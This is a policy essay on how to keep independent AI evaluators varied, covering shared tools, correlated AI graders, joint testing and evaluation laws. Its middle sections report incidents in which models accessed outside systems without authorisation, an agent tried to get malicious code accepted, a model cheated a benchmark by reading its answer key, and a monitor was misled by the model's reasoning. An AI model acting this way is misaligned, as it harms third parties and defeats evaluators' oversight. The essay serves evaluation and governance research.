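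The OECD says in its online catalogue of AI tools that releasing Inspect will allow "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world". Consistency helps people compare results, but a second evaluator needs nearly the opposite to find something new.

### Cyber tests that went wrong in 2026

In July and August 2026, companies and evaluators disclosed that AI models had acted outside the limits of cybersecurity tests. In most of these tests, testers had switched off some of the model's safeguards and asked it to find a piece of text hidden in a simulated network.

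OpenAI was the first to disclose an incident, in which its models broke out of one of its test environments and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude reached the real internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. All six runs used environments built by the security firm Irregular. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, also in an Irregular environment.

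Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had done something similar. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular had also told these models that they had no internet access, and the made-up target happened to share its name with a real website. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) identifies Meta as the third company whose model compromised an outside organisation during testing with Irregular. Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator had given Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, but it had not published a full report by mid-August.

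ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* cautions against treating the summer's disclosures as a single failure, and three of them did not involve Irregular.

| Models | Who provided the test environment | Internet access | Irregular involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude models | Irregular | Left open by mistake | Yes |
| OpenAI models, in outside tests | Irregular | Left open by mistake | Yes |
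| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular | Left open by mistake | Yes |
| OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face | OpenAI | None directly, but the models broke out | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | Open on purpose | No |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Frontier Security | Mostly blocked, but GitHub was reachable | No |

Irregular and Anthropic give different accounts of how widespread the common fault was. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the customers' disclosures all concern one issue, which came from a single test scenario. Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Both agree about the case in which the made-up company shared its name with a real one. If Anthropic is right about the others, the shared name cannot explain all the incidents, and the wider fault was that nobody had checked whether the environments were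 really offline.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection before Anthropic began its search on 23 July, although the earliest incident dates from January. The small number of affected runs, six in 141,006, helps to explain the delay. Someone who read a thousand transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Irregular also says that it typically has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and that software built to flag attacks is of little use when attacking is the task.

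Sharing a supplier exposed three companies to the same fault, but it also helped the warning spread. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. If each company had used a different supplier, and each supplier had made its own mistake, each company would have had to discover its own problem. Anthropic made its discovery through a search that also depended on OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face.

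### The test that nobody had designed

UK AISI's incident happened in its own research environment, where it had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick the maintainer of a real open-source project into accepting malicious code, and the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

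Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. The difference is large, but the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Much of the total therefore comes from a few connected chains of events.

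Mythos 5 had also been responsible for the incident at Irregular that worried Anthropic most. Irregular told the model it was offline, whereas UK AISI deliberately gave it internet access. The set-ups differed, so a quirk of either one is less likely to explain the model's behaviour. But both evaluators asked the model to attack something with its usual filters off, so their results are less informative about ordinary use.

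Anthropic's own tests before release had not revealed a problem this serious. In a longer assessment published after the first report, Anthropic withdrew its early view that the incidents were mostly operational failures. It now describes two faults in the models: "biased reasoning", in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness in pursuing a task. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. A mistake in some of UK AISI's instructions had created a similar exercise by making the task look impossible to solve within the rules.

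When Anthropic deliberately built a test of this kind, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The right test would have been likely to catch behaviour this common, so the tests before release evidently didn't cover it. Misconfigured environments exposed a weakness that properly designed ones had missed, which is evidence for variety in testing.

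The environments also shared gaps, although different teams built them. UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time, and Anthropic says such monitoring would have helped reveal the problem at Irregular sooner. Neither set of instructions made clear what the agents could do on the open internet. UK AISI admits it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic similarly says a range containing only made-up targets can appear low-risk. The separate teams seem to have made the same assumption, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers forgot the same angle.

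The fixes could also make evaluators' methods more alike. Irregular is writing a white paper on running such tests safely, and OpenAI wants to bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to improve shared practice. Common rules for containing tests are sensible, but Irregular also argues that some scenarios are less realistic without internet access, because real attackers have it. If every evaluator cut off access, none would see what a model does with it. UK AISI plans finer controls on its simulated networks instead of a complete ban.

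### The model that found the answer key

Frontier Security, an American start-up, tested the defensive cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in an environment built with Inspect. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the network settings blocked most of the internet but left GitHub open, because it was on a list of sites allowed for installing software. The model downloaded the benchmark's public files from GitHub and read the solution, which affected its score. Frontier Security concluded that the model had not solved the task.

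Frontier Security and UK AISI then disagreed about who was responsible for the opening. Frontier Security called it a leak in the sandbox. UK AISI replied that Inspect is free software and that "users are responsible for configuring the tool to suit their needs" (Ticong, 2026, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*). UK AISI had also published guidance on configuring it. On this evidence, the fault lay in one user's settings, which other users of Inspect may not share.

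Paganini suspects a wider problem. If other models have found the same opening without anyone noticing, a benchmark's published pass rates may partly reflect network settings. This could happen wherever evaluators copy a configuration along with a benchmark, but the report on Kimi K3 does not show how many have done so. CAISI searched its older transcripts and found little successful cheating on two public benchmarks, though newer models may be better at finding such openings.

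Other evaluators also tested Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind the most recent leading models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found it much more reliable over long sessions than the open models the firm had tested before. These findings are compatible because the first compares Kimi K3 with the strongest models and the second with weaker ones. The joint assessment counts as one independent evaluation, even though two governments took part.

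### AI graders that make the same mistakes

Two teams can write quite different tests and then use the same AI model to decide which answers pass. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) warns that an AI grader can be inconsistent between runs and may share the biases of the system it is marking. Human marking is still the most reliable option but is hard to do on a large scale.

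Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

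Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to make similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. So a strong grader model from a rival company is less independent than an evaluator might expect.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with a difficulty in measuring such similarity. Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right. The measure they proposed therefore removes the agreement that one would expect from the models' accuracy alone:

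similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 0.3%, so they should agree on about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity score is about 0.46, where 0 means no more agreement than their accuracy predicts and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

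Goel and colleagues found that AI graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. If that trend continues, AI graders will provide a less independent check at the same time as human graders find it harder to keep up.

A small calculation shows how this could distort a test. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong, and the grader has no answer key and relies on its own knowledge. If the grader also gets half of those questions wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the model on 60% of that half, it accepts 30% of the model's errors. The measured error rate is then 14% instead of 20%, ignoring any right answers the grader rejects. A second evaluator who uses the same grader will accept most of the same errors, so the two results will match and seem to confirm each other.

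Many graders have an answer key or a detailed rubric, which leaves them less to judge. The danger is therefore greatest where nobody can write a key in advance, such as in deciding whether a model deceived someone. But the comparisons of models' errors come mostly from questions with known answers, so it is uncertain how strongly they apply to judgements about deception.

Anthropic's investigation of the 2026 incidents gives a more direct example of an AI checker adopting another model's mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for signs of sabotage or serious recklessness in a model's reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The cyber classifiers that Anthropic uses with Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied closely.

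The same investigation found that a model's judgement depends on what it has just read. Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the original to see signs of a real system. Graders based on the same model can therefore disagree if they see different material, while a persuasive account can lead different graders to make the same mistake.

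### Who runs a joint test

The international network of government institutes has published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined the reports on all three and recorded what each of the network's ten member institutes did. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. An exercise in February 2025 covered cybersecurity and safety in several languages, and one in July 2025 covered AI agents. Every member except the United States took part in the July exercise. The researchers found no later published exercise.

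In each exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform. It also wrote the labelling guide, built the score calculator and led the analysis. The members discussed the categories of harm together, and Kenya's institute labelled and analysed the answers in Kiswahili.

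Kenya did more in the exercise on agents. Its staff built new tasks and tools to test regional concerns about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Only one other institute outside the leaders contributed new tasks. A lead institute ran Kenya's tasks, and they were scored with the leaders' instruments. Kenya widened what the exercise tested, but any fault in how the models were run or scored would have affected everyone's results.

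Automated scoring in that exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Speakers of these languages can catch scoring errors if they check the answers, as Kenya's staff did for Kiswahili, but no Indian institute belongs to the network. According to the study, the people best placed to notice the automated grader's mistakes had the least control over it, though the records are not enough to show that this division of work caused the mistakes.

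Some participants did not rely on the lead institutes. Australia ran independent tests in both of the later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests or variations of them in the last one. Such tests can show how far a result depends on one institute's software or settings. When only a lead institute runs the models, nobody can tell whether a low score is due to the model or the testing setup.

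Wealth does not fully explain who ran the tests. Neither Canada, a rich country, nor Kenya has any documented model runs in the exercises. Both wrote analyses for particular languages and contributed to the cybersecurity work. It is unclear from the published reports whether either institute wanted to run models itself, and a small institute may reasonably prefer to contribute what others cannot.

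The study also looked at 12 AI evaluation projects concerning Africa from 2022 to 2025. Some of these were alike more because of their tests than because of the machines. Uhura, a project by the African research community Masakhane, translated English benchmarks. Another Masakhane benchmark, AfroBench, covers 64 African languages but adapted many of its tasks from English datasets. Such tests can show that a model works badly in a particular language, which an English test could not. They are less likely to reveal a problem that the original authors never considered, and a low score may reflect a poor adaptation as well as a poor model.

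The study gave its highest independence ratings to two projects that controlled both their design and their resources, one by Sunbird AI in Uganda and one by South African researchers studying sentiment analysis. This is partly a result of the study's definitions, which include the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. But no team with full control over design received a high rating unless it also controlled its resources.

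### What common methods are good for

The strongest practical argument for sharing tools is that many evaluators could not work without them. If Apollo, a specialist organisation, would have needed months to build some of Inspect's features, a university group would probably never build them. With free tools, a doctoral student can spend that time testing an unusual idea. Sharing tools may therefore increase the variety of evaluators, even while reducing the variety of software they use.

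Common methods also help people interpret disagreements. Suppose two institutes each give a model 100 tasks, and the model has an even chance of passing each one. Their scores will differ by ten points or more about one time in six, just by chance. If the institutes also use different instructions, time limits or tools, the gap may grow for reasons that have little to do with the model. A reader who sees 45% from one institute and 58% from the other cannot tell whether the lower score reflects a real weakness.

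The evaluators' work shows that test settings can greatly affect results. Meta and Apollo Research got different results on whether Muse Spark does badly on purpose, possibly because one described the stakes more explicitly than the other. Scores on UK AISI's hacking tests rose with a better scaffold. Singapore AISI says results for complete AI products are especially hard to compare because they depend heavily on how and where people use the product, and it calls for shared reporting standards.

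If evaluators shared every setting, though, they would also share any mistakes in those settings. Apollo's more explicit scenario may have brought out the behaviour that Meta's version mostly missed. If so, dismissing the difference as noise would discard a finding. An evaluator can check by rerunning both versions many times to see whether the gap shrinks, as it would if it were due to chance. If the gap remains, the settings matter, and the next question is which version is closer to the situation people are worried about.

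Repeating another team's test exactly can reveal that the team made an arithmetic mistake, used the wrong version of the model or had a lucky run, but it cannot reveal problems the test was not designed to find. Joint exercises mostly help catch mistakes and lucky runs, and a network that keeps publishing them may end up with very reliable answers to a narrow set of questions.

### Networks and schools of thought

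Evaluators may also resemble each other because they know each other. Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva (2026), quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, fear an ideological "monoculture" and warn that many current evaluators have "much cultural or social entanglement" with employees of leading AI companies. Both groups often belong to the same professional and social networks and share "similar schools of thought" about the risks of AI.

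Their concern differs from the one about shared funders because it would remain even if every evaluator had its own neutral funder. People who read the same essays, attend the same conferences and move between the same few organisations are likely to form similar views about which failures deserve a month of work, even if they don't intend to favour any company. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with forensic science, which had to develop safeguards because expertise and good intentions do not prevent bias. Experts' beliefs can affect what they notice and which evidence seems worth pursuing.

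Catastrophic risk is the clearest case of a shared priority. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of the largest developers' assessments of catastrophic risk, and two federal proposals for licensed evaluators also focus on it. Kalkar and colleagues criticise a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government could act only against an imminent catastrophe, such as one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They object that the bill puts the developers' agenda ahead of harms that are already happening and far more common.

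Other laws are broader. Connecticut's pilot scheme will let up to five organisations test AI systems against standards of risk and harm set by the state, though developers need not take part. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to examine systems where people use them. For accessibility, this could mean including disability rights advocates and people with disabilities on a red team, and trying out the product in homes and workplaces. Tests of the underlying model alone would be unlikely to reveal, for example, that a blind user cannot get past one of the product's screens.

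There are good reasons for many evaluators to study catastrophic risk. A failure that could kill thousands of people deserves more attention than one that wastes their time, even if it is much less likely. Ordinary customers can notice and report everyday faults, whereas society may not recover from a catastrophe. Only a few organisations have the security and access to study the most dangerous capabilities, so it makes sense for them to spend most of their effort on those.

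Evaluators with the same priorities do not always use the same methods. Transluce and Apollo Research, for example, look for deception in quite different ways. Evaluators in these networks also sometimes disagree with the companies they know, as METR did when it rejected Anthropic's argument about the risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Without a comparison of the subjects and methods of evaluators inside and outside these networks, Bogen and colleagues' warning rests on plausible reasoning about how people influence each other.

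Contests in Singapore and elsewhere have looked for everyday harms such as bias and misinformation, but the people who study these harms mostly work with the public versions of models. The evaluators with the deepest access concentrate on scheming, sabotage, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development. If a company's training records contained an early sign of an everyday harm, such as a model learning to flatter lonely users, few of the people allowed to read those records would be looking for it.

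The response to the summer's incidents also relied heavily on one organisation, METR. It worked with Redwood Research to assess how OpenAI's models behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic then signed an agreement with METR for an initial eight-week investigation of the four incidents involving Claude. UK AISI said it also intended to bring in METR for an independent review of its own incident.

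This gives METR an unusual chance to compare what happened in environments run by a developer, a commercial firm and a government. METR's involvement has already helped in a small way, because Anthropic found that its first search had missed some transcripts while it was gathering material for METR. METR is also one of the few organisations with the skill and trust to do the work. But if an assumption its staff share leads them to overlook a cause in one investigation, they are likely to overlook it in the others.

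## How can evaluators be kept different from one another?

Evaluators who choose their own methods tend to use ones they already know. Variety therefore depends on whoever commissions the tests, which may be a funder, a regulator or the company that built the model. Few of them have tried to arrange variety for AI models, so much of the evidence on how to do so comes from software and usability testing.

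### Different methods, separate work

The most direct way to keep evaluators different is to tell each one which method to use. In the example of a model with 100 weaknesses, a second team using method A leaves 25 of them unfound, while a team using method B leaves seven. But whoever commissions the evaluations has to know roughly what each method is good at. The railway researchers knew because they had planted the faults themselves, and nobody has comparable figures for most tests of AI models. A bad guess can leave more weaknesses unfound than using method A again, as in the example, where a much weaker version of B left 29. Dictating the method also takes away some of the freedom that makes an evaluator independent.

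A gentler approach is to let evaluators propose their own methods and then choose proposals that differ. Kalkar and colleagues want each evaluator to record a plan before testing starts, naming the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it will need. They intend the plan mainly as a basis for access, pricing and accountability. But a funder could also compare plans and, if two described nearly the same test, ask one team to change its plan before anyone had spent much money.

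Evaluators should also finish their searches before comparing results. A team that reads another's findings first will probably look in the same places and miss more of the same weaknesses. Separation removes only that one cause of shared misses. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked apart and still made the same mistakes. Separation also duplicates work. Teams using A and B both find 27 of the 100 weaknesses, which the second team could have skipped if it had seen the first team's list. But the repeated finds confirm that the weaknesses are real, and capture–recapture needs them to estimate how many remain.

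The rule needs an exception for urgent dangers. When Anthropic found that Irregular's test environments had an open internet connection, Irregular's warning let OpenAI look for the same problem two days later. Waiting until every evaluator had finished would have been reckless.

### Tests that the developer has not seen

Developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, so evaluators have good reason to keep some tests private. But an evaluator who tests a closed model through the company's API sends the company every question in readable form. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but companies rarely share the weights.

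MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a way around this, which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tried with Google in the summer of 2026. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and questions from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Both were encrypted before they went into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the computer's owner cannot read. The two sides approved the code that would run there and agreed who would receive the results beforehand. Under the design, any code that one side kept hidden could call only approved functions, none of which could reach the network. Only AVERI decrypted and marked the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

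The pilot did not fully achieve this design. AVERI knowingly left some of Google's code uninspected. Google's own services also signed and checked the certificate showing what had run, so the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. The model fit on one chip, unlike the largest models. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

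Outsiders cannot check private tests. AVERI, for example, gave its findings to Google in confidence, and nobody published a score. CAISI's private hacking benchmark was easier to cheat on than two public ones. Two evaluators with private tests may also be asking nearly the same questions without knowing it. They could check by publishing retired questions or letting a trusted third party compare the sets. AILuminate's makers keep questions in reserve to replace the ones in use.

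### Different graders

Two evaluators who use the same AI grader share its mistakes. In the earlier calculation, the grader accepted 30% of a model's wrong answers.

Suppose the second evaluator uses a different grader, which also accepts 600 of the 2,000 wrong answers, only 300 of which the first grader also accepted. Together, the two graders catch 1,700 errors. A person has to settle the 600 wrong answers they disagree about, as well as any right answers that only one of them rejects. At two minutes each, the 600 would take 20 hours.

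The gain from adding a second grader depends on how much the two graders' mistakes overlap, and choosing one from another company may not reduce the overlap much. Having people mark a random sample of answers is a better check, especially if the sample includes answers on which both graders agree.

### Rotation and reserved places

Changing evaluators from time to time brings in people who have not yet used up their best ideas, as happens when new hunters join a software bounty. It also gives each evaluator less time to become friendly with the company it checks.

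But with rotation, each new team has to pass security checks and learn the company's systems, and may find less in its first months than the team it replaced. A company with three evaluators could limit the loss by replacing one a year, so that two always know its systems. Rotation adds little if the new team works like the old one. It is also slow compared with the pace of model releases. According to a figure in Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release a model about every two months, so an evaluator with a one-year term would see about six. Rotation also needs qualified replacements, and there are hardly any while METR is taking on so many of the most sensitive investigations.

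Reserving places for academics, newcomers and people with local knowledge would enlarge that supply and protect methods that an ordinary competition would reject. A funder who ranked teams by the total number of weaknesses they found would never hire one that used method C, although C can find half of the ten weaknesses that A and B cannot detect. Finding some weaknesses takes local knowledge and no hacking skill, as it did for the German speaker at DEF CON.

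Reserved places also have drawbacks, because small groups need supervision and their reports may take more work to check. Kalkar and colleagues would adjust the requirements to the size of the organisation, so that a small one could write down its procedures and conflicts of interest without hiring compliance staff. They would also license evaluators for particular kinds of work, such as testing AI tutors in classrooms, and let several groups form a consortium with one accountable leader. Those rules would make it easier for a university group with one unusual skill to take part.

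### A report that shows the overlap

It is hard to tell whether any of this works unless evaluators publish how much their findings overlap. The table shows what such a report might look like for the model with 110 weaknesses. The methods are invented, and the figures are the expected averages from the example, rounded to whole numbers.

| Team | Method | Software and grader | Confirmed finds | Found by no other team | Also found by another team |
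|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Automated attacks | Inspect, AI grader | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| B | Reading records of the model's work | Own software, expert reviewers | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| C | Long conversations in Kiswahili | Public chat interface, native speakers | 15 | 6 | 9 |

Together the three teams find 99 separate weaknesses. Team C finds the fewest, but six of its findings are ones the others missed, whereas a third team using method A would add about four. The next funder could conclude that C's method deserves more money. A full report would also give the hours each team worked, what it looked for and did not find, and any weakness that one team considers serious and another harmless.

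Publishing the counts should be safe even when the weaknesses must stay secret, since a count of 30 doesn't help anyone attack a model. But somebody other than the company has to see all the full lists to match them. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending every full report to the body that licenses evaluators, which could then do the matching. They also propose giving standards bodies and policymakers anonymous summaries of recurring failures and of how well evaluators perform.

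The three teams submit 135 finds in total, so checking and matching them would cost $67,500 at the $500 per find assumed earlier. If each team charged $100,000, that would add more than a fifth to the bill. Publishing unique finds could also tempt evaluators to report one weakness as three, so whoever does the matching has to be independent of all the teams.

### The evaluators' own proposal

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions that would make embedded evaluators credible. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the open letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the heads of many evaluation groups. It was published on 18 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators.

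The second condition is that companies "incorporate differing viewpoints and areas of expertise" by embedding several evaluation organisations across the main areas of risk, each with deep technical knowledge of its area. Companies should also allow and encourage evaluators to say where their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's staff.

The other four conditions concern evaluators' independence from the company, openness about methods and findings, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. They support the second condition, because an evaluator who fears losing access or funding is less likely to publish a disagreement.

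A company could meet the second condition even if no two of its evaluators looked for the same thing. OpenAI's agreements come close to this, because its four assessors study largely separate subjects. When only one of them studies a risk, no other assessor can reach a different conclusion about it. The letter calls its list incomplete, and an obvious addition would be to have at least two organisations study each of the most serious risks, using different methods.

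### What the law requires

Voluntary arrangements last only as long as companies want them, so several governments have begun to write rules. Some of the American rules rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), the bodies that the proposed pooled fund would pay. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for IVOs, quotes Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that the government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licensed experts verify whether companies achieve them. This allows IVOs to use different methods but does not guarantee that they will.

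| Rule | Status | Evaluators a developer must have | Must methods differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Applies to companies that sign it | Qualified outside evaluators, with no fixed number | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, audits from 2028 | One auditor a year | No |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026, criteria due by January 2028 | None | No, but each IVO proposes its own |
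| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026, pilot scheme | None, though the state may approve up to five IVOs | No, and all work to the state's standards |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026, not passed | One IVO and one yearly compliance audit, for the largest developers | No, but each IVO proposes its own |

Of the five, only the European code clearly calls for companies to use more than one evaluator. Companies that sign it must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time, as AVERI notes in the MINT Research account. For monitoring after release, the code requires an adequate number of evaluators but doesn't say how many. A company could still choose two firms that run the same test.

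The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring a yearly independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire a competent third party in which it has no financial interest. The audit covers compliance with the law, including whether the company follows its own published safety framework, so an auditor might complete it without testing a model. Auditors must also follow generally accepted standards, which will tend to make their work alike. But each report must describe its methodology, and the company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Once several companies have published reports, anyone can check how similar the auditors' methods are.

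California's law creates a group of approved evaluators (IVOs) without requiring anyone to hire them. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes each applicant list the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and each approved IVO must report on its methods every year. The state could use this information to look for gaps and duplication, but it must also try to align its criteria with existing audit standards to promote "consistency, comparability, and reliability", and to accept work that companies have already done for similar requirements. These are sensible ways to save money, but they discourage a second, different evaluation. The main incentive to use an IVO is that a court may consider its audit as evidence if someone sues over harm.

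Connecticut's pilot is the best opportunity to measure what a second evaluator adds. A policy institute must evaluate the pilot and make recommendations, according to the state legislature's research office (OLR, 2026). If a company agreed, the state could have two approved IVOs check the same system separately, then publish how much their findings overlapped. Because both would work to the same state standards, the comparison would show what different methods add.

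The federal bill is the most demanding of the American proposals. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in a House committee. Its strictest rules would cover developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), each of these developers would retain one licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. A separate yearly audit would check whether the company followed its own safety framework. The IVO and the auditor would at least check different things, because a company can fully follow an inadequate framework.

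Three provisions could make evaluators more varied. Applicants for a licence would propose their own methods and explain how they would keep up with the technology, and they could lose the licence if the methods became obsolete. An IVO could also subcontract part of its work to specialists. But it would probably choose specialists it already knew, and they would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, which a small academic group might not be able to do. The government could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" findings. That would help catch errors in the original report, but the second IVO would need a different method to find what the first one missed.

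The bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on the IVO market and on how independent IVOs are of the AI industry, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Lawmakers could also ask the auditors to report on how independent IVOs are of each other. The summary also says that the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements, a clause aimed at laws such as Illinois's. The federal IVO could therefore replace the Illinois auditor instead of adding a second opinion.

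### The case for one standard test

One could also argue that lawmakers are right not to ask for variety. The usual comparison is car safety, where a testing organisation drives each new model into the same kind of barrier at the same speed and measures the forces on the dummies inside. Buyers can then compare cars, and manufacturers know what they have to achieve. If every car faced a different test, it would be hard to tell whether a good result came from a safe car or an easy test.

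AI companies would also benefit from a single trusted tester. One clear pass mark would stop a company from choosing the most lenient of five evaluators. A single tester would also reduce duplication. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns of duplication when many groups develop their own guidance without coordinating, and of confusion about which guidance applies where.

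Shared criteria can even expose a blind spot that companies have in common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies on the same 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best policy on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified. This shared weakness would have been hard to establish if 12 reviewers had each used a different checklist. The scores measure only what companies promise, which may differ from what they do.

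*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the government's own testing body, CAISI, can't simply run the tests because they don't exist yet. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, similarly prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards written into law, because capabilities and best practices change. Both favour the federal bill, but the point is a good one. Engineers largely agree on how to measure the force on a crash-test dummy's chest, but there is no comparable agreement about how to measure deception. The argument will weaken as the methods improve.

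Crash testing also shows that manufacturers can focus their improvements on what they know will be tested. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation funded by insurers, began to test crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier. Many manufacturers strengthened their cars in response. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned a good rating on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. The federal government also runs its own crash tests, so American car buyers have long had two testers with different tests.

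### A common core with room for other tests

Evaluators could combine the two approaches by giving every model the same small set of tests and spending the rest of their time on tests of their own. Suppose two evaluators each have time for two rounds of testing on the model with 110 weaknesses. If both use the standard method A in both rounds, about 22 weaknesses remain undetected. If each uses A once and then its own method, B for one and C for the other, about eight remain. Their results from the shared round are still comparable, and a large difference between the two scores may be due to a mistake in one evaluator's settings.

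Evaluators could save more time if one trusted body ran the core tests once for everybody. They could then work only on their own methods. But any mistake by that body would affect everyone, so another evaluator should occasionally repeat some of its tests.

The main danger is that the core will grow until it uses up the budget. Each addition will seem reasonable, and a company that has passed the official tests may see little reason to pay for others. This could happen under the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, who want a standards body to define approved testing methods and would eventually require IVOs to use validated ones, though they also fear that evaluation could shrink to a checklist. Validation protects clients from worthless tests, but a new method has little record to support it. A regulator could allow for this by reserving a fixed share of each evaluator's hours, perhaps half,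 for methods outside the core, as long as the evaluator labelled the results as exploratory.

The core also has to change. When an evaluator's own test exposes the same weakness in several companies' models, that test is a good candidate for the core and could replace an older one that every model now passes. The insurers' institute did something similar when it turned its passenger-side crash test into a regular rating in 2017.
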